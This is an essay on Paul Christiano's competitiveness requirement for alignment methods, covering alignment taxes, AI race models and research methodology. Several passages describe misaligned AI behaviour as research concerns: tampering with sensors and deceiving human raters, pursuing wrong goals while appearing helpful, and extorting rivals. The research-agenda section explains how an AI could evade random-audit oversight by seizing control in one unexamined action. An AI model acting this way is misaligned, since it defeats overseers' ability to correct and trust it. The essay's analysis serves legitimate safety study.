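# The Competitiveness Requirement in AI Alignment as a Forecast and as a Design Constraint

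## What it means for alignment to be competitive

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what the people who run them want. An alignment method is competitive if the AI it produces is not much more expensive, less capable or more restricted than the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Between 2016 and 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that the field should look for competitive methods. People have since used his argument both to predict what AI developers will do when safer AI is more expensive or less capable, and to decide which research is worth doing.

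Christiano was still a doctoral student when he wrote the first of these texts. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) also credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In September 2026 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee.

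### Prosaic AI alignment

In November 2016 Christiano published an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. Artificial general intelligence is a system that can do the full range of things people can do. It would be "prosaic" if it came from machine-learning techniques that researchers already know, with more computing power and better engineering but no new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, which was enough for his purpose. If general AI might come from known techniques, researchers could already describe roughly what the system would look like and start asking how to align it.

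Christiano worried mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such a system might become superhuman at anything with a score, such as making a profit, while nobody knew how to write a score for "what we actually want". Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible and that safe AI would need a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that no one had an argument for infeasibility anywhere near rigorous enough to settle the matter. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world badly needed to know, because it would then have to rely on coordination among developers.

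The 2016 essay sets no explicit standard for how far an aligned system may fall behind an unaligned one. It argues that developers could agree to run powerful systems only in some handicapped form, but that any one of them could then gain by not fully complying. The explicit requirement came a few months later.

It had forerunners, though. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano had urged researchers to test methods on existing systems and to prefer those that would keep working as AI improved ("AI control" was then his name for alignment). A companion post, *Scalable AI control*, defined the goal as minimizing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. It also said that a technique that made future systems only 1% harder to deploy "would seem great". Both posts are listed on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*,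 whose index page he last edited on 2 February 2016, so they probably predate the prosaic essay by most of a year or more.

The slides for Christiano's January 2017 talk *Scalable AI control* compare two machines, a "benchmark AI" made from whatever ingredients the field has available and an "aligned analog" made from the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it must remain so as the ingredients improve. The first machine is now usually called the unaligned benchmark, meaning the possibly unsafe design that a safe version has to match in usefulness. According to the slides, each possible design poses its own problem, so finding an aligned analog of one kind of learning system does not solve the problem for another.

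In the talk, Christiano sketched one candidate, an aligned analog of a standard form of reinforcement learning. A human expert trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then make decisions together, more slowly than the agent would alone, and those decisions are used to train a stronger agent. The process then repeats. For this to work, the team has to outperform the agent and remain aligned at every step, which Christiano listed among the unsolved problems.

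### The three desiderata of February 2017

In February 2017 Christiano wrote that he was most interested in alignment methods with three properties, and that most research programs were very unlikely to deliver them.

- Secure: the method works even in the least convenient circumstances, as if nature were an adversary looking for its weak point. Researchers have to argue for this by analysis, since trying a system out and finding that it behaves does not establish it.
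- Competitive: the aligned system is as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means.
- Scalable: the method keeps working just as well when the learning system underneath becomes much more powerful. A reward function that engineers write by hand probably fails here, because a clever enough system will find the places where it departs from what they meant.

He introduced competitiveness with a joke that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. A spreadsheet will never deceive its owner or seize a data center, but it also can't do the work people want an AI to do. Safety alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the only question is how much one has to sacrifice to get it.

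Christiano spelled out what "no sacrifice" would involve. Developers would not need extra engineering for each new domain, nor much more data or computation, and the alignment method would not force them to use particular techniques or prevent them from using others. By this 2017 definition, a safety proposal that bars developers from using some training technique is uncompetitive from the start, even if the technique is useless today. The ban could put those developers at a serious disadvantage in five years if everyone else relies on the technique by then.

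Competitiveness and scalability also depend on each other. If a method breaks each time AI improves, someone has to keep repairing it, and the work may grow until developers must choose between alignment and capability. The older *Scalable AI control* gives an example of a method that fails by falling behind. A car trained to copy human drivers will at best drive like a human, including the few hundred milliseconds a person takes to react to brake lights. A system trained directly to avoid crashes and arrive on time doesn't have to reproduce that delay, and its advantage over the imitator grows as learning technology improves.

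Christiano also gave a more exact criterion. He would count a method as a success if the additional resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and running overhead shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Suppose more powerful systems require larger projects, and alignment takes the square root of a project's total resources. A project of 100 units then uses 10 on alignment (10%), one of 10,000 uses 100 (1%), and one of a million uses 1,000 (0.1%).

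This formula restricts the long-run trend in the surcharge for alignment but not its level at any given moment. A flat surcharge of 1% fails the test because it never shrinks as a share, although Christiano had earlier said that such a surcharge would seem great. A method that tripled the cost of the next generation of systems would pass, provided that the share fell away later. The trend may well be what matters to a researcher choosing a problem to work on, but a company with a rival releasing a model next month has to care about the level.

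When a reader asked for something even more formal, Christiano described a recipe. It applies to a research program that might yield powerful AI, such as the search for better deep-learning models and better ways of training them on ever larger hardware. The recipe turns the program's intermediate products (the hardware, models, and training algorithms) into an aligned AI that can compete with whatever the program itself would have produced. The effort this takes should be sublinear in the effort that went into the program. Christiano thought that requiring constant effort would be too strong. He also suspected that recipes exist for only some research programs, and wanted people to treat the others with care.

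The reader then pointed out that two programs might each have a recipe while a combination of their products had none, so someone could merge the two into a powerful unaligned system with no aligned equal. On that view, the only meaningful unit is the whole world's AI research taken as one program. Christiano did not deny that combinations could bring new problems. He planned to handle one technique, then another, then the pair, guided by guesses about what developers would deploy. That is a reasonable way to work, but it implies that nobody can permanently certify a method as competitive, because the benchmark changes whenever someone finds a new combination.

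### The alignment tax

Since 2019 most people have called these costs an alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an unaligned one, in performance, money or time. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that Christiano gave at a conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and notes that he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In the talk Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

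*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) had made a closely related argument two and a half years earlier, in the same month as Christiano's three desiderata. It compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He appealed to ordinary engineering, where NASA has written nearly bug-free software at something like a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Yudkowsky was estimating the overhead of alignment, while Christiano was saying how large it ought to be. One can accept both claims, but a delay of that size would put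 the careful project well outside anything Christiano would call competitive.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that with no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version of a system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. Real cases should fall somewhere between, and Christiano distinguished two responses to them. The first is to accept the tax. Individual developers may be persuaded to bear it, or groups of them may agree to bear it together. The second is to reduce the tax, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they catch up with the others, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use.

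The tax in this scheme covers less than the word "safety" might suggest. Christiano posted his overview diagram that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the tax applies to only one branch of it. Making AI competent and coping with AI's effects on society are separate branches. A company that spends money to stop its model from making arithmetic mistakes is paying for competence, even if the mistakes are dangerous.

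OpenAI's researchers soon used the phrase "alignment tax" in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, then described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposed measuring such losses in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering to match the old performance, the tax is T%. One way to use that computation is "best-of-*n*", in which the model generates *n* answers and keeps the best. A model that always has to run best-of-2 does twice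 the work, so its tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax for running best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but it should be 30%, because the model generates only three extra answers on those tasks.) This measure is useful because it can be converted into money. But it assumes that more computation can restore the lost performance, and a model that refuses a legitimate request may well refuse it on every try.

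Performance taxes can also be negative. Human judges on average preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on prompts that people had typed into OpenAI's own testing page. GPT-3 was hard to use, and the training that made InstructGPT more aligned also made it more helpful.

Development taxes cover what a company spends up front on researchers, computing and human feedback to align a model. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. He added that most of this would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which is close to the sublinear cost Christiano had asked for. Best-of-2, by contrast, doubles the cost of every answer, however powerful the model becomes.

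The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, it was about nine months. Leike thought OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months because the code and data were already in place, but he warned that more capable models would eventually need new techniques, which would again take time to develop.

How much an alignment tax matters depends on what the system is for. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research and don't have to compete for customers. If their work would cost 1% of the budget for a new model without the tax, a performance tax of 1,000% raises that cost to only 11%. The same tax on a commercial chatbot would make every answer eleven times as expensive.

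### Two ways to read the requirement

Christiano's early texts sometimes mix prediction with method. The January 2017 slides set the goal of an efficient aligned analog, then describe what happens if researchers miss it, which is that there is an incentive to skimp and unaligned AI gains influence. The February essay supports competitiveness with one reason about rivalry between developers and another about how easily researchers fool themselves. But Christiano separated prediction from method in *Scalable AI control*. There he guessed that AI would probably turn out fine without any special work on control, and stressed that he was studying bad trajectories to find research problems, not to make a forecast. He wrote that a car designer still thinks about safety features even though next year's model will no doubt have sensible ones.

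The requirement that a bridge be affordable has the same ambiguity. Read as a forecast, the competitiveness requirement means that developers under competition will drop costly safety methods, much as one might predict that a town will never build a bridge beyond its budget. Read as a design constraint, it means that alignment researchers should require their proposals to be low-cost, much as an engineer may work to a budget without any opinion on what the town council would do with an expensive design.

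## The claim as a forecast that costly safety methods will be dropped

As a forecast, the competitiveness requirement is based on the disadvantage that some safety methods create for developers who use them. Developers who skimp on these methods gain ground, and unless something stops this, those who accept the most risk will build the most powerful systems. Christiano's qualifications make the prediction much weaker than "safety always loses".

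### Why skimping pays

Christiano's 2016 essay on prosaic AI describes a hypothetical automated company trained with reinforcement learning to maximize profit. At first, the company benefits its shareholders, who control its computers and reward signal, and the law can restrain it much as it restrains other firms. A far more capable version might sell cheaper goods than any human company, but it might also manipulate government policy or extort its rivals. By then it could be too powerful for its owners or the police to control.

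Developers might therefore agree to handicap such systems, but a handicapped system earns less, so any one developer could gain by not fully complying. Christiano added that some people might prefer a world run by machines, and that even a few defectors might quickly overtake an honest majority.

Suppose ten companies of equal size reinvest everything they earn. Nine restrict their AI and grow by 20% a year, while the tenth does not and grows by 50%. After ten years, the tenth company is larger than the other nine combined. All nine still restrict their AI, but together they make up less than half of the industry. The result depends heavily on how much the restriction slows growth. If the tenth company grew by only 22% a year, it would need more than 130 years to overtake the other nine combined.

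In February 2017 Christiano argued that nobody can use an uncompetitive safety method unilaterally. Developers who lack a competitive method must give up some efficiency to keep reliable control of their systems. By default, the most efficient systems will then come from whoever is willing to run the largest risk of catastrophe.

The words "by default" leave room for governments to require adequate spending on alignment or restrict the kinds of AI that companies may deploy. Christiano expected such rules to be very hard to enforce within one country and even harder to enforce between countries, because a country that handicapped its own AI industry might fall behind a less prudent one. The forecast that costly methods will be dropped is therefore conditional on coordination failing.

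Competition could lead developers to drop costly safety methods even without an arms race between states. In a 2018 interview, Christiano described competitive pressure as in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could keep what it had and develop AI as slowly as it liked. But most resources, especially those in space, belong to nobody yet, and whoever advances faster will get more of them. He then partly retracted the claim, because most people want to be richer next year and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without a rival. He guessed that without competition the problem would be perhaps a third as large.

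### How much cost the forecast allows

In March 2018 Christiano wrote that the further aligned AI falls short of the unaligned benchmark, the stronger the pressure will be on everyone to "give up on aligned AI and take their chances". A small shortfall would therefore create only a little pressure, though the quoted words alone sound like a prediction of collapse.

In the February 2017 text, Christiano wrote that society will ultimately be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment, but that a larger loss makes the coordination problem harder. He had already hinted at this in the January slides, writing that if researchers fail to produce an aligned equivalent of the best AI, society faces a legal and political problem whose "difficulty depends on how close we got". A method that closes most of the gap is therefore still valuable, since it leaves less for politicians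 and regulators to do.

Christiano predicted that developers would mostly keep safety measures that barely reduced competitiveness and mostly drop those that reduced it a lot. The threshold would depend on how well developers and governments cooperated, and he didn't say where it would fall. In the 2016 essay, he thought people could probably handle the problem of defection, though with a significant risk of trouble. That risk would grow if AI progressed surprisingly fast, if alignment turned out to be very hard, or if politics were tense and development was split among many groups.

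In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022), Leike wrote that even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market. He was considering companies that sell other firms access to language models to build into their software. These customers can switch suppliers easily, so a company that charges 10% more for the same work could lose many of them in the long run. He also mentioned that less restricted rivals of the image generator DALL·E 2 were more widely adopted, but noted that the products differed in other ways too.

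His figure assumes that rival companies start with about equally capable models and that nobody enforces a common alignment standard. A company with a lead can accept a larger increase in computing. In his 2021 conversation with Filan, Christiano estimated very roughly that the computing power needed for a given AI task halves every year. At that rate, a method that needs 10% more computing power sets a company back about seven weeks, and one that needs twice as much sets it back a year. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival could use the first method and still match the rival's product, but it would lose nearly all of its lead, and a company that started level with its rival would fall behind.

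Leike also thought that costly methods would struggle even without competition. A less capable model is worth less to customers, high development costs put off investors, and each day spent on alignment forgoes sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned model. This is close to Christiano's remaining third, and it complicates the forecast, because a company that drops an expensive safety method might have dropped it even as a monopolist.

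### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put the argument into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

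The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

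Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, and enmity is 1. If both take full precautions, A wins. But A's success is worth nothing to B, so B has an incentive to win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. A then cuts its own safety slightly to regain the lead, and the two keep cutting in turn until A's safety has fallen to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities. To catch A at that point, B would have to abandon safety completely, and an AI that is certain to cause a disaster is also worth nothing to B. The more capable team still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

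If enmity is 0.5 instead, the cuts stop earlier, when A's safety is 0.6. B could catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. If B lets A win, there is a 60% chance of a success that B values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. B therefore gains nothing from further cuts, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions.

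Racing leaves both teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before it knows its capability. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, each team's expected payoff is 1/6. It would be 1/2 if both could bind themselves to full precautions.

The parameter *μ* in Armstrong and colleagues' model plays nearly the same role as an alignment tax, though they didn't write about alignment taxes. Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point. That point can outweigh any difference in skill if capabilities range from 0 to 1 (*μ* = 1), but it seldom decides the race if they range from 0 to 10 (*μ* = 10), where it is only a tenth of the range. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

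| Cost of full safety, as a share of the capability range | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The risk falls steadily as safety requires less sacrifice, which is the pattern Christiano described. But these percentages are shares of an abstract range of capability, so the bottom row is not evidence for or against Leike's 10%.

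The table also shows that information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would decide the race. When capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close its rival is. More enmity always raises the risk too. Adding teams also raises it in most cases. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

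### What the race model assumes

The model produces these results partly because the first team to finish takes everything, with no market in which several companies sell similar products. In the 2018 interview, Christiano instead said that the first developers of very capable AI would probably release it into a world already full of AI that was almost as good. They would have little slack and make no enormous profit. This would both weaken and strengthen the forecast, because a smaller prize gives companies less reason to take risks with safety, but close rivals make any handicap more harmful.

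Later models suggest that the size of the winner's advantage matters a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers two states, one ahead of the other, that could both pause work on superintelligence. As the winner's advantage shrinks, a mutual pause can become stable, meaning neither state would gain by leaving it. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, since neither state is then sure there is a race to win.

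In the 2013 model, teams also choose their safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which may reverse the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the paper, low risk keeps the firms racing forever, high risk rules out racing, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. That last result makes sense if restraint depends on each firm seeing that the other is also holding back.

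*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms doubt whether their rivals are rational, every equilibrium may involve racing to disaster. A firm that is willing to stop at a dangerous point might still carry on because it doesn't trust its rival to stop. Christiano's worry about a few defectors is similar, since a cautious majority has to plan for the least cautious developer it can imagine.

Together, the models support the claim that competition can make it rational to cut safety even when everyone would prefer that nobody did, depending on the prize, the danger, how close the rivals are, and what they know about each other. This claim is narrower than the one people often draw from the 2013 paper. All of these models also leave out things that restrain real companies, such as courts, insurers, and employees who might quit.

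### From incentives to behavior

One can accept all of this and still reject the forecast, because an incentive is only one influence on behavior. Restaurants have an incentive to save money on hygiene, but most still serve safe food. A developer may also have strong reasons to resist the incentive to drop costly safety methods, including a wish to avoid catastrophe. Christiano conceded this in the 2018 interview, saying he was very uncertain how much the people developing AI would care about these risks and how far out of their way they would go to avoid them.

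His February 2017 argument partly avoids the objection, because it doesn't require the typical developer to give in. In the example of the ten companies, nine behaved well throughout and the outcome was the same. As long as someone is willing to skimp and can keep growing, the careful developers lose influence even if they never give in. The argument is strongest when a careful developer has a capable rival close behind. It is weaker when the reckless developer has only a small fraction of the leaders' computing power, because that developer may stay behind however many precautions it skips, and a regulator can shut it down.

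*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence on how people respond to a race. It analyzes the choices of 338 people who were paired online as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the company in front won a large prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

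Players often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Both preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and neither did a player's general appetite for risk. In a later exploratory analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

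The forecast depends on this sort of defensive reaction, which appeared in people who had no special liking for risk. But every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the other player did, which is closer to Leike's point about incentives without competitors. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A real AI company might impose most of the harm on other people, which would make skimping on safety more tempting, but it would also have regulators and its reputation to think about.

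After the COVID-19 pandemic, Christiano became more pessimistic about how people would behave. He told Filan that the response had been around the bottom quarter of what he had expected, and that he now took less comfort from questions like "why wouldn't people just do X?" He thought a society might fail to take fairly obvious precautions even when many people knew about the danger.

Christiano also thought people might be persuaded to hold back some kinds of AI, which could be expensive, but he was unsure for how long. If developers were warned only of some general risk and told that they should perhaps do less, each would probably answer that someone else would do it even worse. He was more hopeful about cases where the danger came with a definite remedy. On that view, a costly method that demonstrably works should be harder to abandon than an equally costly one whose benefits are still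 in dispute. Neither Leike's percentage nor the race model includes this difference.

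## The claim as a design constraint on research

Christiano supported the design constraint with a method for finding research problems and an argument about the mistakes researchers make when they guess at future costs.

### Starting from an unsafe design

Christiano's method starts from an unaligned benchmark. He works out how this design could cause a disaster, then looks for a version that avoids the disaster and is nearly as efficient.

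In March 2018 Christiano worked through a benchmark based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In his design, one network suggests actions and estimates how well they will turn out. Another predicts what the system will observe after it acts. A third, trained on human ratings, predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations. The system then searches through long sequences of actions for those that people would rate highly. Christiano thought this system might decisively outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

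He also thought it would be dangerous, partly because people would rate only the predicted observations. A plan can therefore score well either by making the world better or, generally more easily, by controlling what reaches the sensors. People could try to catch this by checking each action, but as the system improves they will no longer understand the reasons for many of its actions. Even an AI of human ability could secretly help an outside attacker corrupt the sensors. Searching for the highest possible rating also, in effect, selects for the deceptions that people are least likely to notice.

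The networks might also learn the wrong goals. Many networks would do equally well on the training examples, and some would be pursuing something other than what people want. Christiano compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness and produced creatures with many other goals. He expected training to produce a system with somewhat wrong goals that tried to appear helpful because appearing helpful served those goals.

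Finally, the network that predicts ratings might give absurdly high scores to strange observations that never came up in training. People could rate those observations too and retrain the network. But if each repair only makes such observations harder to reach, the system that eventually reaches them may have physically overpowered its operators.

The competitiveness constraint limits which remedies a researcher can accept. Allowing only actions that a person fully understands could make this design safer, but it would remove much of the design's advantage over a person. Christiano wanted a version nearly as good as the benchmark that never did anything terrible. For that he needed techniques that reliably eliminate bad behavior, a usable definition of "bad", and a way to strengthen human judgment without much overhead, all of which were open research problems.

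A fellow alignment researcher described this approach as asking why the benchmark works. Researchers should then either build an aligned system that is capable for the same reason or find a fundamental obstacle to doing so. Suppose the benchmark works because gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network in small steps, finds a network that scores well on some measure of competence. The aligned version should then use gradient descent on a combined measure of competence and alignment. Safety researchers are a small minority in AI and are unlikely to discover a better route to powerful systems themselves, so it is practical for them to use the best route others have found.

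*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, shows how the constraint can shape a design. In the scheme it describes, a person and a team of trusted AI systems supervise a newer AI. Thoroughly examining the newer system's reasoning takes enormous resources, so the supervisors do it only occasionally, at random, and penalize any sign of subversion very heavily. Suppose an examination takes 1,000 times the resources of the action it covers. Examining every action would multiply the system's resource use by about 1,000, while examining one action in 100,000 would add only 1%. However, random examinations would do little to stop an AI that could take control in one unexamined action and so escape the penalty.

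### Why the standard is strict

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017) gives two reasons for requiring competitiveness. The forecast is based on one of them, that developers can't use uncompetitive methods unilaterally. The other, which Christiano listed first, is that researchers can easily tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive proposal will be.

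A proposal to forbid some training technique, for example, is clearly uncompetitive, but nobody can predict whether the ban will eventually put developers at a 2% disadvantage or make their systems useless. A researcher who has spent years on the proposal will be tempted to say that the disadvantage will probably be tolerable, and others will find it hard to show otherwise. Christiano thought that people who make such predictions easily become too optimistic, and that a stricter standard makes it "much easier to stay honest".

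He defended his other two desiderata in the same way, arguing that it is easy to be too optimistic about whether an insecure method will work out or when an unscalable one will break down. More generally, he held that research done long before anyone needs it should meet standards that are clear even when the future is uncertain. He added that a method that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in situations they can't.

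One reason to treat competitiveness as a design constraint is that researchers are tempted to underestimate how much a safety method would add to the cost of a system that doesn't exist yet. This reason doesn't depend on how developers behave, so the constraint could hold even if the forecast failed. If every AI company signed an enforceable agreement to spend up to 30% more for safety, the forecast that they will drop costly methods would be wrong for any method below that limit. But researchers would still have to judge whether a proposal would add 20% or 200%, and they would still be tempted to guess low.

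Reason A does assume that lost performance matters for some reason. If a safe AI could be a thousand times slower without anyone being worse off, there would be no need to estimate the slowdown. Christiano's essay gives a reason unrelated to rivals, which is that giving up on superhuman performance would forgo a huge amount of value. One of his examples of superhuman judgment is laying out a city. People living in a worse city lose something even if no competitor builds a better one. This premise is much weaker than the forecast, and few people would dispute it.

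A strict standard helps researchers avoid accepting bad methods, but it also makes them reject more good ones. A method that always adds 4% to the cost of a system fails, and so does one that always adds 400%, even though the difference would be enormous to anyone paying for it.

When the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, republished the essay two years later, a commenter worried about this kind of error. The commenter thought the three desiderata were very hard to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for something clearly sufficient and relax the requirements only after finding a fundamental obstacle. But even if the requirements were impossible to meet, researchers might never find out. They could spend several years trying to make AI provably robust and neither succeed nor learn why they had failed, while the systems companies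 built turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. The example is about security, but researchers might also spend years looking for a method with no lasting overhead when every company would have accepted an overhead of 4%.

Christiano's essay already contained a partial answer. He saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and he thought there was a significant chance that researchers could achieve the goals or would have to weaken them only slightly. If there was an obstacle, understanding it would help researchers decide which parts of the problem to concentrate on, and it would help society prepare institutions to cope with whatever alignment methods could not do.

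This is a good reason to look for obstacles, but it doesn't help when nobody finds one, as in the commenter's example. The commenter doubted that conceptual thinking would often produce such clear results, but was somewhat unsure because that kind of thinking has occasionally been very important. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often hard technical problems have clear answers. If they usually do, a few years of work under a strict standard should produce either a method or an explanation of why none exists. Otherwise, researchers need a rule for when to settle for less, and the 2017 essay doesn't give one.

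### Judging the trend in cost

A method meets Christiano's sublinear criterion if its share of a project's total resources shrinks towards zero, even if the amount it uses grows greatly. Suppose a method takes 10% of a project's resources today, and the amount it needs grows as the project's total resources raised to the power 0.8. When the project's total resources are 1,000 times as large, the method uses about 250 times as much as before, and its share has fallen to about 2.5%.

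The table compares this method with one that always takes 3% and one that starts at 60% and then grows at the same 0.8 power.

| Size of project compared with today | Starts at 10% | Always 3% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 10% | 3% | 60% |
| 10 times | 6.3% | 3% | 38% |
| 100 times | 4.0% | 3% | 24% |
| 1,000 times | 2.5% | 3% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.6% | 3% | 3.8% |

The 3% method fails the criterion, although it is the cheapest of the three until the project has grown about 400-fold. The 60% method passes, but the project would have to grow more than three-millionfold before that method's cost fell below 3%. A company under competitive pressure might well keep the 3% method and immediately drop the 60% one. Someone who relied only on the forecast would therefore recommend the one method that the criterion rules out.

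One can defend the criterion with reason A. In an online discussion of his approach, Christiano said he didn't know whether aligned systems would take 1,000% more work, 10% more or 0.1% more. He thought the theoretical question was whether the overhead had to be linear, growing in proportion to the total work, or could be sublinear. A theorist may be able to answer that without knowing what AI will cost in ten years. But showing that a method's overhead is sublinear isn't enough to get it adopted. If companies refuse the method while it takes 60% of their resources, they may never use it at the scale where it would take only a small share.

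Christiano guessed that sublinear overhead was possible, though he knew of a few problems that might lead to a proof that it wasn't. One involved a system that learns to predict how highly people would rate a translation and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. He said that algorithms like this, which do useful work by optimizing over a model of a person, could well be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal. Earlier obstacles of this kind had come to look surmountable.

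In the same discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that such a proof probably didn't exist. Some possible AI designs are almost certainly both efficient and aligned, so a fundamental obstacle to building them is unlikely. They will just take more time and money, for many messy reasons. A system that serves complex human values is more complicated than one with a simple goal, which makes it more expensive to design, program, maintain and secure. Its developers also have to keep each new version aligned. Dai thought that a proof could at best rule out a tiny fraction of possible designs, and that people would respond by assuming that some other design would work. Dai didn't want Christiano to stop, but wanted other people to pursue approaches that didn't depend on his success.

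Christiano replied that he had never expected alignment to come without tradeoffs. He was also asking whether a particular research program has a recipe for aligning its products, which is a narrower question than whether efficient aligned AI exists at all. He thought researchers would probably find either the recipe or an argument that none exists. Even a proof that a single program has no recipe would be useful, because he expected it to persuade people to be careful with that program.

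Christiano was confident because he believed that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a good reason. A standard example of impossibility in machine learning is that training data can't guarantee a system will behave well in situations clearly different from that data. The hard computing problems called NP-complete are an exception, because nobody has proved that they have no fast solution. Computer scientists still find it useful to know that a problem is NP-complete.

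Another participant suggested that failures could be informative even without a proof. Researchers might spend up to ten years building aligned versions of many algorithms and find that each was weaker than the original because it left out some source of the original's power. If they also had good reason to think that every later attempt would fail the same way, they would have found something close to a fundamental obstacle. This seems to me a better answer to Dai than hoping for a proof, but collecting the evidence would take years, while AI kept improving.

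Dai's argument also poses a problem for reason A. If most of the overhead of alignment comes from maintenance, security and other practical details, Christiano was right that nobody can estimate it in advance. But then it would also be hard to tell whether a proposal is plausibly competitive, since a theoretical design doesn't include those details.

### Using the constraint to compare proposals

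*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares alignment proposals using two questions about alignment and two about competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead completely. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the tasks people want advanced AI to do.

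Without a requirement like competitiveness, "do nothing" would be an excellent safety proposal, because it has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe. Hubinger rejected it because it also does nothing to reduce the risk from everyone else's AI. A useful system might reduce that risk, even if it didn't sell well, by helping with alignment research, showing others how to build safe AI, or giving its owners a decisive advantage they could use to reduce it.

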